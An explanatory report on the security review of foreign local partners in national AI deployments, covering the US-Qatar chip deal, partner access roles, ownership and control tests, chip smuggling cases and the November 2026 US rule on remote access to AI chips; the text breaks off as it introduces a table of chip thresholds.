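# Security Risks of Foreign Local Partners in National AI Deployments and How to Assess Them

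## What a foreign local partner does in a national AI deployment

A country that wants its own AI capability usually buys the chips, and often the models, from abroad. A domestic firm, called the local partner, owns the site, runs the servers or handles the data. The government that licenses the exported technology regards this partner as a foreign company with access to chips, models and data. A reviewer (a government body, or sometimes the supplier itself) has to decide whether to let the firm take part.

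In a recent case, the United States said it will authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, press release, 23 November 2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qai, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate. The terms cover physical access to the chips, remote access over a network, and "know your customer" checks, in which a data centre must establish who is renting its machines. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, will monitor compliance.

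"SI" in that title stands for "Super Intelligence", which US agencies have used instead of "AI" since late September 2026. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) is the web page of an office that was still called the National AI Center in April. The new term covers ordinary AI, regardless of how capable a system is.

Qatar's stated reasons for having its own AI firm, Qai, rather than leaving the whole business to US operators, are partly economic and partly about control. In *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions*, the government presents the company as a way to diversify the economy and promises AI that users can fit to "their needs and values". Qai belongs to the Qatar Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund, and is meant to develop, operate and invest in AI infrastructure at home and abroad and to offer computing power to others.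 A state-owned firm is also well placed to get the land, electricity and permits that this infrastructure needs. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi already had state-backed AI firms, HUMAIN and G42. Semafor compared Qai with them in *Qatar launches $20B AI push to compete with Saudi, UAE* (2025), when Qai signed its first public deal in December 2025.

The exporter has its own reasons to agree. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* argues that such sales reduce the world's reliance on systems from adversarial nations and keep the United States technologically dominant. But once the chips are in a data centre abroad, its operators decide from day to day who uses them. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best US chips may be able to rent them over a network from a third country. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence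 Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to close that route.

### Chips, weights and licences

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many multiplications and additions in parallel. US export rules rate its computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it does per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 989 × 16, or 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it does about twice as many operations, so its TPP is about the same. An H100 is small enough to smuggle, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), while some other AI hardware, such as Cerebras's WSE-3, is much harder to steal.

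A developer trains a model by feeding a very large amount of data through a cluster of such chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with a copy can run the model, even without the developer's consent. Developers of closed-weight models keep these files secret and let customers send queries to the model, while developers of open-weight models publish the files for anyone to download.

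Inference is the running of a trained model to answer queries. Training can happen almost anywhere with enough power, but inference works better near users because distance adds delay, which Brookings gives as one reason the choice of site differs by workload. A country that wants AI for its own ministries and companies mainly needs inference. If the model is closed-weight, either the country's queries go to servers abroad or a copy of the weights goes to servers in the country. Much of the argument over local partners comes from that choice.

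An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer and destination, often with conditions attached. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of AI chips from the US, and its requirements can also apply to later re-exports and to transfers within the same country. Renting out a chip's computing power moves no hardware. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a BIS rule from November 2026, therefore places new restrictions on exports to overseas data centres that remotely supply large volumes of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China.

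### The five layers

The most convenient vocabulary for describing a deployment comes from the American AI Exports Program (since renamed the American SI Exports Program), which promotes packages of US technology to foreign buyers. Commerce chose the programme's first 33 consortia in November, as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The April call for proposals, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), divides the AI stack into five layers. The short explanations below draw on both the call and the programme's *AI Consortia*.

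1. **AI-optimised hardware and related infrastructure.** Chips and other accelerators, servers, storage and networking, and also cloud services.
2. **Data pipelines and labelling systems.** The tools that collect, clean and prepare data for a model.
3. **AI models and systems.** Large general-purpose models, or smaller specialised ones.
4. **Security and cybersecurity measures.** Whatever protects the integrity of the models, the data and the machines underneath.
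5. **AI applications.** Products for a particular sector or task, such as healthcare, finance, defence or government administration.

A standing, or "pre-set", consortium has to cover all five layers, even if a given sale uses only some of them. An "on-demand" consortium, which companies form for one deal, has to cover only the layers that the deal requires. A local firm may then supply the rest.

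Land and electricity fit this scheme poorly. The programme's website includes data centres and cooling in the first layer, but the April notice makes energy, telecommunications and fibre optional topics for a proposal. A firm that owns the land and the power connection may therefore barely appear in a layer-by-layer description of the package, even though it can turn off all five layers at once.

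### What Commerce calls the local firm

The International Trade Administration defines a **local implementation partner** as an entity in the export market that provides "local deployment, integration, training, maintenance, or similar support". The partner need not join the consortium, and if it doesn't, applicants have to identify it only when they need its name to calculate the share of US content in the hardware. They must still explain in general terms who will "build, own, operate, deliver, and support the package", which should reveal a partner with a large role but might not reveal a small maintenance contractor. The programme also excludes partners with certain ties to a "country of concern", as defined in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, but the consortium is largely left to check unnamed partners itself.

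A **National Champion Enterprise** is a foreign firm with a much bigger part. It provides the largest share, by value, of the products and services in the hardware layer, or the AI models, or both. Commerce allows this only in exceptional cases, which it decides individually after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, and only if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the package advances the US national interest. The firm can have this status only in a package for its home country. A foreign firm can also be an ordinary consortium member without leading either layer.

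Many local partners fall under neither term. The Qatar deal is an agreement between governments, and Commerce used neither label for Qai when it announced the deal. "Local partner" is a broader term for any firm based in the country of deployment that owns, operates, supplies or supports part of the stack.

### Roles and access

In a security review, what a local partner does matters more than what it is called. A landlord owns the land and the building and often supplies the electricity. A data-centre operator runs the servers. A reseller buys computing power in bulk and rents it out in smaller amounts. A data handler collects, stores, cleans or labels data. A model supplier provides the model, perhaps one for the local language. An integrator connects the model to a ministry's or company's software and maintains the connection. An investor provides money in return for a stake and, often,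 board seats.

Here is what each job usually gives a firm, before any contract, licence or technical safeguard takes something away.

| Role | Can physically touch | Can log in to | Can read | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord and power supplier | Building, power feed, cooling plant, often the point where the fibre enters | Door, camera, power and cooling controls | Who comes and goes; how much power the site draws | The whole site |
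| Data-centre operator | Every server, chip, disk and cable | Server-management and network systems | Anything on the machines without encryption, including weights and customers' data | Any server, or any customer |
| Reseller of computing power | Nothing, if it rents from an operator | Customer accounts and the system that allocates chips | Customers' names, payments and usage; the content of their work only if it also administers the machines | Any customer's account |
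| Data handler | Disks and documents on its own premises | Databases and labelling tools | The raw data, often with personal details | The supply of data to models and applications |
| Model supplier | Usually nothing | The channel for updates; the running model, if it hosts it | Its own weights; users' queries and the answers, if it hosts the model or receives the logs | Updates and support; the model itself, if it hosts it |
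| Integrator | Equipment, during installation and repair | Administrator accounts on applications, and the databases behind them | Whatever those accounts open, often including passwords for other systems | Applications and their connections |
| Investor | Nothing by right | Nothing by right | Board papers, budgets, perhaps customer lists | Further funding |

Exporters worry most about the operator's row. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and a skilled administrator may be able to copy it then. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data and weights encrypted even in use, so the machine's operator cannot read them. This removes entries from the "can read" column but not from the "can switch off" column, since anyone who controls the power can still stop the machine.

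A small passive stake is probably harmless, but an investor with enough votes can choose the managers who hold all the other kinds of access. Investors also take on operating work. Qai's $20 billion joint venture with the asset manager Brookfield is meant to develop and manage infrastructure as well as pay for it, according to Semafor, and Brookfield also intends to explore building in other countries with Qai.

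One firm often holds several of these roles, as Qai is set to do, and the combined risk can be greater than the sum of the risks in each row. If the reseller and the operator are separate companies, a reviewer can compare the reseller's customer list with the operator's record of what the machines did. If one company does both jobs, the same people write both records, so comparing them is no longer an independent check. A firm with a narrower role can pose less risk. At the US-operated sites in Qatar, for example, a local firm might supply only the building and the power, in which case it could stop the work but would have a hard time reading it.

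### Partner risk and location risk

Some of what can go wrong has little to do with the partner. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Middle East facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the US cloud company. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage, according to Brookings. Vetting a local partner would not have prevented this. Six people told Reuters that the war also led the United Arab Emirates to start revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). They described a rethink of how and where to build, a separate question from whether to trust G42, which leads the consortium for the campus according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

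Brookings divides the dangers of overseas AI data centres into four categories: theft, sabotage or covert access; the reach of host-country law; long-term dependency on the host; and physical vulnerability. A reviewer can separate partner risk from location risk by imagining that a completely trusted company takes over the local partner's job on the same site. Any danger that would disappear is a partner risk, and the rest are location risks. Drone attacks and an unreliable electricity grid would remain. The danger that the operator's management will secretly rent chips to a forbidden customer would disappear or nearly disappear, since even a trusted company can hire a dishonest technician.

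Host-country law creates both location risk and partner risk. A court order to hand over data binds a US operator in the country as much as a local one, so it is a location risk. But a state-owned partner may have less reason to fight the order, and the state, as its owner, may not need an order to get the data. Dependency also depends on both location and partner. The host state gains leverage from having costly infrastructure on its soil, whoever runs it, and gains more if its own company holds the administrator accounts.

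Partner risk and location risk need different remedies. Screening, contracts and monitoring can reduce partner risk. For location risk, a reviewer can ask for reinforced buildings or air defence, or keep the most valuable work elsewhere. Brookings doubts that hardening is reliable against sustained swarms of cheap drones, and notes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the physical safety of the machines. A reviewer who confuses the two risks may reject a sound partner because of its neighbours, or approve a dangerous site because the partner is friendly.

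### Foreign to whom

AWS is a foreign company to Qatar, just as Qai is to the United States. A host government therefore has good reason to review its American supplier as carefully as the United States reviews Qai.

In its review, the exporter mainly worries about leakage, such as chips going to another buyer, a hostile military renting computing power, or someone copying the model's weights. The host's main worry is dependence on a supplier that might stop updates, withhold spare parts, withdraw the model, or obey its own government's order to cut the service. A condition that lowers the risk in one review can therefore raise it in the other. For example, a remote shut-off reassures the exporter because the supplier can use it to stop misuse, but the host fears losing the service that way.

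Dependence and leaks can threaten both the United States and the host country. Brookings warns that the United States could become dependent on host states if enough of its AI infrastructure moves abroad, and a host's confidential data can leak through a foreign supplier. A deployment can also involve a third country. Semafor reported that G42's data-centre firm has expanded into Saudi Arabia, where it is foreign to both the Saudi and US governments.

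## Who owns, controls or influences the partner

Qai's owners are easy to trace because it belongs to the Qatar Investment Authority, which the Qatari state owns. Other local partners have several investors, some of which are companies with investors of their own. A reviewer needs to know whether anyone who owns, controls or influences the partner could use it to reach the chips, models or data. The concern is usually a firm or government that US law restricts.

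**Ownership** is a share of a company's equity, which gives the owner a claim on its profits and usually some votes. **Control** is the power to decide important matters, such as who runs the company and which contracts it signs. Someone with **influence** can't dictate a decision, but the company has strong reasons to go along with them, perhaps because it owes them money.

Contracts can give ownership, control and influence to different parties. Suppose two investors each hold 49 percent of an investment fund and the general partner, who manages it, holds 2 percent. Under the US foreign-investment rules in *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations), the general partner alone controls the fund if it alone makes the important decisions. With the same percentages, all three have control if each investor can also veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives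 on company boards.

### The 50 percent rule

The Entity List is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) list of foreign parties that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods, and for some of them BIS refuses by default. The list had more than 3,400 parties in September 2025, according to Kharon, a company that sells screening data. At that time the restrictions did not cover a legally separate foreign subsidiary unless BIS listed it too, so a listed firm could set up a new company and buy through it.

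BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which it published in the Federal Register (2025). The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more. The calculation goes like this:

1. Add up the stakes of all the listed parties, whether or not they have anything to do with each other.
2. If the total is at least 50 percent, treat the company as if it were listed.
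3. Count that company's own stakes in other companies in the same way, and continue down the chain.

In BIS's example, listed Company A owns 35 percent of Company C and listed Company B owns 15 percent. Together they own half of C, so the restrictions apply to C. The restrictions also apply to Company D because C owns half of it, even though A and B's combined economic share of D is only 25 percent. If A and B face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply.

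BIS took the method from the Treasury, which has long used it for sanctions. BIS's published answers to exporters' questions don't fully explain how to count indirect holdings, but the law firm Davis Polk expects BIS to follow the Treasury on this too.

The rule considers only ownership, so it does not cover a company that a listed firm controls with a stake of less than 50 percent, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* points out. It also extends restrictions only to a listed firm's subsidiaries, and Kharon notes that a listed firm's unlisted parent stays unrestricted. Such a parent could wholly own a local partner, making the partner a sister company of the listed firm, and the rule still would not apply. However, BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared directors as a "red flag", which obliges the exporter to investigate further.

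Any test of this kind also depends on who is on the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US interagency panel had approved adding more than 100 Chinese firms, including the AI developer DeepSeek, but that as of June the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing. A subsidiary of one of those firms would pass the 50 percent test because its parent was not listed.

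The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. Under the Federal Register notice, the rule would return automatically unless BIS extended the suspension. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end date to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension with the trade truce. China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 US entities for the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

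In early December 2026, the older, narrower approach applies. A licensing officer can still consider a partner's ownership, but the restrictions on a listed parent don't pass automatically to its separate subsidiaries. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, a partner that passes in December could come under restrictions in January even if its shareholders stay the same, so it makes sense to do the 50 percent calculation now.

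### Control without a majority

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of US businesses, defines control as the power to decide important matters, "direct or indirect, whether or not exercised". This power can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a special share, a contract, or an informal arrangement between shareholders. The committee has no authority over a data centre in Doha, but its definition is useful there because control does not depend on owning a particular percentage.

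Some of the matters the regulation lists as important fit an AI partner well: moving or closing facilities, signing or ending significant contracts, appointing senior managers, setting the policy on confidential technical information, and hiring or dismissing staff with access to sensitive technology. At a data centre, the last two would probably cover who gets an administrator account and what that person may do with a customer's files.

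The regulation's worked examples show that an investor's rights can matter more than the size of its stake. An investor with 7 percent has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 9 percent has control if it can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. But an investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not have control, and neither does one with 20 percent that has irrevocably agreed to stay passive. Common protections for small shareholders, such as a right to block the sale of the whole business, don't amount to control by themselves.

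This test is hard to use everywhere because it takes much more information than the 50 percent calculation, which needs only a shareholder list. Judging control requires the shareholder agreement, the company's articles and sometimes its loan contracts, which an exporter may never see. BIS chose 50 percent partly because exporters already did that calculation for sanctions, and it invited comments on a lower threshold. A threshold of 25 percent would cover more companies, but it would still miss the investor with 7 percent. With any fixed threshold, people also know exactly how large a stake they can hold without triggering it.

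### Influence

US industrial-security rules apply to American companies that need access to classified information. eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines **foreign ownership, control or influence** as a foreign interest's power to direct or decide matters affecting a company's management or operations, in a way that could expose classified information or harm the company's work on a classified contract. The power may come from shares, contracts or a say in who joins the board, and it counts even if it is indirect or has not been used.

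That definition is close to control. The wider idea of influence is clearer in the regulation's remedies for it, which are separate from those for foreign ownership. A company may have to change or end loans and contracts with foreign interests, resolve "problem debt", reduce its income from abroad, or show that it could survive financially without the foreign interest. These measures address the influence of a lender that can call in a loan or a customer that provides most of the revenue, even if that lender or customer owns no shares.

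To use the definition on a local partner, a reviewer has to adapt it to cover whether a third party, such as a company from a country of concern, has this kind of power over the partner. Read literally, it would flag nearly every partner in the world, because partners like Qai have owners that are foreign to the United States by design. The adapted definition also replaces classified information with chips, model weights and customer data.

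In May 2026 the US Department of Defense (2026) also proposed a rule that would apply these checks more widely, to reduce risks from beneficial ownership and foreign influence among its contractors. The rule would cover contracts and subcontracts above $5 million even when they involve nothing classified, according to the law firm Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026). The department estimates that the rule could affect over 37,000 entities, more than 21,000 of them small businesses. Ordinary commercial contracts would be exempt unless an official found a security risk. A contractor would have three business days to report the details of any ownership change that might put it under foreign influence. A review of an AI partner needs a similar reporting requirement, since a data centre operates for many years and the partner's shareholders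 can sell at any time.

### The tests in the AI export programme

The Commerce Department wrote a separate test for its packages of US technology into the April 2026 call for proposals. The International Trade Administration excludes any consortium member, subcontractor or local implementation partner that has its legal seat or principal place of business in a country of concern. It also excludes any that is "owned or controlled through a majority voting or equity interest" by such a country, its companies or its nationals. The law firm Pillsbury lists the countries as Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Maduro-era Venezuela, and notes that China here includes Hong Kong and Macau. Because the test covers nationals, a Singaporean company would fail it if a Chinese citizen owned 60 percent of it.

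Owners of AI models face a stricter test. US persons must own and control at least 51 percent of the company, and no country of concern may own or control it through "a voting or ownership interest". Because that phrase doesn't include the word "majority", the strictest reading would bar a developer with a single Chinese shareholder, a rule any publicly traded company would find hard to comply with. The phrase more likely means that a minority stake disqualifies the developer only if it brings control. The notice doesn't define these terms.

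There are two ways around the 51 percent requirement:

- **Open-weight models.** A US-owned company can satisfy the requirement in the developer's place by deploying, adapting, securing and supporting the model. An American integrator could therefore offer a French open-weight model, but not a Chinese one.
- **National Champion Enterprises.** Commerce can exempt such a firm from the whole model-owner test, but the majority test still applies. A national champion with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder would not be automatically ineligible, though Commerce could still turn it down.

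The stricter test for model owners is reasonable because a developer can alter its model through an update. But a data centre operator may be able to copy the weights and read customers' data, and it faces only the majority test if it joins as a local implementation partner. If the danger comes from a partner's access, the operator should face a test at least as strict as the developer's.

### Three ownership structures

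The table applies the four tests to three hypothetical partners. In these examples, every "barred" holder is on the Entity List and comes from a country of concern. The table also applies the two definitions written for US companies to these partners.

| Who holds what | Affiliates Rule, when in force | "Control" in foreign-investment review | Foreign ownership, control or influence | April 2026 test for a local partner |
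|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barred firm X owns 60% of H, which owns 55% of the partner | Applies | Yes | Yes | Probably excluded |
| Two barred holders own 30% and 25% | Applies | Depends on whether they act together | Likely, depending on their rights | Unclear |
| A barred holder owns 49%, appoints the chief executive and is the sole supplier | Does not apply, but raises a red flag | Yes | Yes | Not excluded |

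**A chain of majorities.** Suppose X owns 60 percent of H, and H owns 55 percent of the partner. X can choose H's board, which votes H's shares in the partner, so X can decide any question there that needs a simple majority. A reviewer who only multiplied the stakes would mistake X for a minority investor, because its economic share is 33 percent (0.60 × 0.55). The cascading calculation in the Affiliates Rule follows these votes down the chain, however small the economic share becomes. After five links of 50 percent each, that share would be about 3 percent, and the restrictions would still apply.

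The cascade can also miss a larger economic interest. If X owned 45 percent of H and H owned all of the partner, X's economic share of the partner would rise to 45 percent, but the rule would not apply because X's stake in H would be below the rule's threshold. X might still dominate H if H's other shareholders were small and scattered, and only a control test would detect that.

If two minority holders own 30 and 25 percent of a partner, the Affiliates Rule adds their stakes to get 55 percent, whether or not they cooperate. Under the foreign-investment regulation, cooperation matters. In its example, a US investor owns half of a company and five unrelated foreign investors share the other half equally. The five have control if they have an informal arrangement to vote together, but not otherwise. Under the regulation, it also matters whether the holders are agencies of the same state.

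Adding the stakes is a sensible starting point because a reviewer can rarely prove that two shareholders have no private understanding, though it will sometimes overstate the danger, for example when the two holders are rivals. The rule is also easy to get around. If the smaller holder sold 6 percent to an unlisted buyer, the listed total would drop to 49 percent and the rule would no longer apply, even if the buyer voted exactly as the seller asked. The April notice doesn't mention adding stakes together.

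**Control at 49 percent.** The holder of the 49 percent stake controls the partner because it can appoint senior managers, a power on the foreign-investment list of important matters. It is also the sole supplier, so even if it gave up the right to choose the chief executive, it could delay spare parts until the partner did what it wanted. The majority test would still let this partner operate a data centre. If the partner owned the AI model instead, it would probably fail the stricter test, even with Americans holding the other 51 percent, because US persons must control the company as well as own it.

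### Tracing the real owners

All of these tests depend on knowing which person or government is behind each stake, and that may not be the owner named on the share certificate. SmallGovCon's *Proposed Updates to DFARS Regarding Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* cites the definition in US securities law, under which someone is a beneficial owner if they have or share voting power over the shares, directly or indirectly, "through any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship, or otherwise".

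A reviewer starts with the partner's list of shareholders. If a shareholder is a company, the reviewer gets that company's list too, and continues until every branch ends at a person, a government or a publicly traded company with no large shareholder. The company at the top of a chain is the ultimate parent. The November 2026 rule on remote access depends heavily on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The reviewer then reads the agreements that can give someone power without shares, such as board appointment rights, vetoes, loans and supply contracts.

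Under the Affiliates Rule, the exporter would have to find out who owns its customer, and it could be liable for an unlawful export even if it made an honest mistake. The government's Consolidated Screening List would not name every company the rule covers. If the exporter knew that a listed party held a stake but could not determine its size, it would have to find out, find a licence exception or apply for a licence. The application would have to explain how the exporter had tried to find out. ArentFox Schiff wonder how BIS would decide such an application if it couldn't determine the size of the stake either.

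Tracing ownership is a large task. In a June 2025 analysis, Kharon found that a 50 percent rule would cover thousands of additional subsidiaries, most of them in Russia and China but hundreds in places such as Singapore, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Kharon has a commercial interest in making the problem look big, but BIS also warns of "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data" in some jurisdictions.

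A company registry often can't establish who controls the partner. It may list the legal shareholder but not the person who tells that shareholder how to vote, and it may rely on what the company reports about itself. If it records only holders above 25 percent, it will also omit five associates who hold 20 percent each.

Nominees are people or companies that hold shares on someone else's behalf. Kharon describes owners who transferred shares to relatives or close associates while the companies kept the same addresses and overlapping functions. In another case, someone set up a company related to Beijing E-Science one week after BIS listed that firm. Tests based on ownership percentage miss a well-disguised nominee because the barred owner holds no shares on paper. Reviewers instead look for circumstantial signs, such as shared addresses, a suspicious founding date, or a shareholder with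 no obvious source of money. Even without the Affiliates Rule, US law forbids an exporter to deal with a company that it knows, or has reason to know, is a front for a listed firm's unlawful purchases, but applying that prohibition depends on someone detecting the front.

When a state investment fund holds a stake in the partner, the ownership may be easy to trace to a government, but it may still be unclear who makes the decisions. It could be the fund's managers, a minister or a member of the ruling family. A fund can also invest through a private vehicle whose manager is the only visible shareholder. Several funds with separate names and small stakes may also be controlled by the same state.

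### Whether state ownership is itself a danger

Some reviewers will be suspicious of any partner owned by a foreign state. A state has intelligence services and may care more about strategic advantage than profit. It can also change the law that the partner operates under. If a private owner breaks a contract, a court can make it pay, but a government may claim immunity or refuse to pay.

The counterargument is that a state can offer guarantees that no private company could. It can let foreign inspectors into a site, prosecute smugglers and order its customs service to help trace missing chips. It may also be unwilling to risk its wider relationship with the exporting country over one customer. Qatar's agreement with the United States is between governments, so a serious breach would cause diplomatic as well as commercial problems.

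US rules don't disqualify a company simply because a state owns it. The industrial-security regulation lists ownership by a foreign government as one factor, alongside security agreements between the countries, the company's compliance record and the sensitivity of the information. Under that regulation, voting trusts and proxy agreements, in which approved US citizens vote the foreign owner's shares, can neutralise even a foreign government's control. State ownership has no effect under the Affiliates Rule unless the owner is a listed party or has listed owners of its own. Under the April notice, its effect depends only on which state is the owner.

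A private partner is not necessarily safer than a state-owned one. The host state can pressure a private company through permits, electricity and the courts, and that state may have promised the exporter nothing. State ownership makes interference easier, but the government would also find it harder to deny responsibility.

The value of a guarantee depends on who gives it and what happens if they break it. The company can't bind the state, so the guarantee has to come from the government. There may be no outside court that can enforce it, so the exporter's main leverage is withholding what it hasn't yet delivered. Chip exports to Qatar are due to run through 2028, so Washington could still withhold later shipments if Qatar broke its commitments on earlier ones, but that leverage shrinks as the chips arrive. A government also can't vouch for what it doesn't know, and a manager at a state-owned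 company can take a bribe as easily as one at a private firm.

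## Diversion of chips and remote use of computing power

A partner with acceptable owners can still let its chips serve a customer whom the export licence excludes. It can send the chips to another buyer or country, which exporters call **diversion**, or keep them in place and rent out their computing power over a network. Both give a Chinese AI developer much the same benefit, since it can train a model on servers in Malaysia about as well as on servers in Shenzhen. They differ for a reviewer because an inspector could find that diverted chips are missing from the data centre, whereas renting out computing power is a cloud company's normal business.

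### Smuggling cases and estimates

Some of the best-documented smuggling took place before the chips reached any data centre. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy a little over 5,000. The company and its owner had falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. In a connected case, prosecutors alleged that smugglers bought chips through front buyers, who claimed to have customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand, and then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

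In a larger case involving complete servers, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the US server maker Super Micro in March 2026, but not the company itself. The case concerns servers worth about $2.5 billion that went to a buyer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that many of the servers continued to China and that the conspirators showed auditors dummy servers.

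Estimates of the total are much larger and much less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated from public evidence that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and people in the trade, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

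Neither method is very reliable. Estimates based on sales offers can be too high, because several traders may advertise the same servers and some may advertise servers they don't have. Estimates based on court cases can be too low, because they include only the smugglers who were caught. Prices are also hard to interpret. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, puts the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million after a sharp rise, which could mean that fewer chips are getting through or that demand has grown.

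### Whether inspectors can count the racks

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that people worry too much about diversion. He said the newest AI chips come in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh about two tons, not in briefcases, so someone can visit the data centre and count the racks.

This argument works well when a partner has a few large, known sites. If all 300,000 chips in the Qatar deal went into racks of 72, they would fill about 4,200 racks, which a small team could count. To look for fakes, the team would need to open only a sample of the servers. Suppose someone has replaced 2 percent of the servers with fakes, and an inspector opens 100 chosen at random. The inspector has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one fake, since the chance of missing them all is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent.

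That calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the servers, opens them and reads the identity of each chip. If the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case existed, they were meant to pass a less thorough check. Many chips also come in eight-chip servers, which are far easier to move and resell than a two-ton rack. A shell buyer may never install the chips, leaving no data centre to visit.

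There are also very few inspectors. According to the Center for a New American Security, BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia in 2025. One officer could properly inspect a few important sites, but not the customers of every reseller in the region. The argument about racks is therefore much stronger for a national deployment that the host government wants inspected than for the small intermediaries that smugglers use.

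### Why barred companies could rent

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best US chips could often rent them lawfully. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant sending someone an item, such as hardware or software, and a customer who logs in to a remote server receives neither.

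Chinese companies found it harder to buy chips for use outside China than to rent them, because of what lawyers call the headquarters test. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country such as China. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing firm therefore needs a licence to receive chips in Malaysia. But for most of the past three years, a Malaysian-owned data centre could receive the same chips without one and rent them to the Beijing firm.

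Another rule nearly eliminated the test. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide, tiered licensing system for advanced chips. Countries and companies that accepted certain security measures would have had easier access, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Most of the requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but industry and US allies protested, and the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

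But the AI Diffusion Rule had also moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips to a different part of the regulations, and exporters were no longer sure whether the test still applied. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) describes a year of confusion that ended on 31 May 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that the test did still apply because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they already had but, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out, did not define the phrase. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, along with a control on exporting the weights of some AI models.

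The headquarters test and the ownership tests each cover some companies that the other misses. The headquarters test applies to a subsidiary whether or not its parent is on any blacklist. However, a firm with several large Chinese shareholders might pass it if the firm has a genuine headquarters in Singapore.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, but says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and that the Treasury wrote it with them. It doesn't regulate renting directly. Instead it makes a licence for the chips depend on who will use them remotely. A company needs a licence to export the chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if all of the following are true:

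1. The goods are advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, or related software or technology.
2. They are for a data centre that will provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company that meets the headquarters test.
3. The amount of computing power is above 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP).
4. The company making the transaction has "knowledge" of this at the time.

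Under the export regulations, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness from a deliberate failure to look, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the D:5 countries, so checking the location of a customer's head office is not enough.

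Normally, a foreign-made product with only a small share of US content is exempt from US export rules. According to Morrison Foerster, that exemption doesn't cover products containing these chips, so assembling them into a foreign server doesn't remove them from US control.

#### The threshold in chips

The threshold in chips is 12,000,000 divided by the TPP of one chip. The table uses the manufacturers' speeds for ordinary ("dense") calculations, as the US measure requires. Advertised speeds are often twice as high because they assume that many of the numbers are zero.

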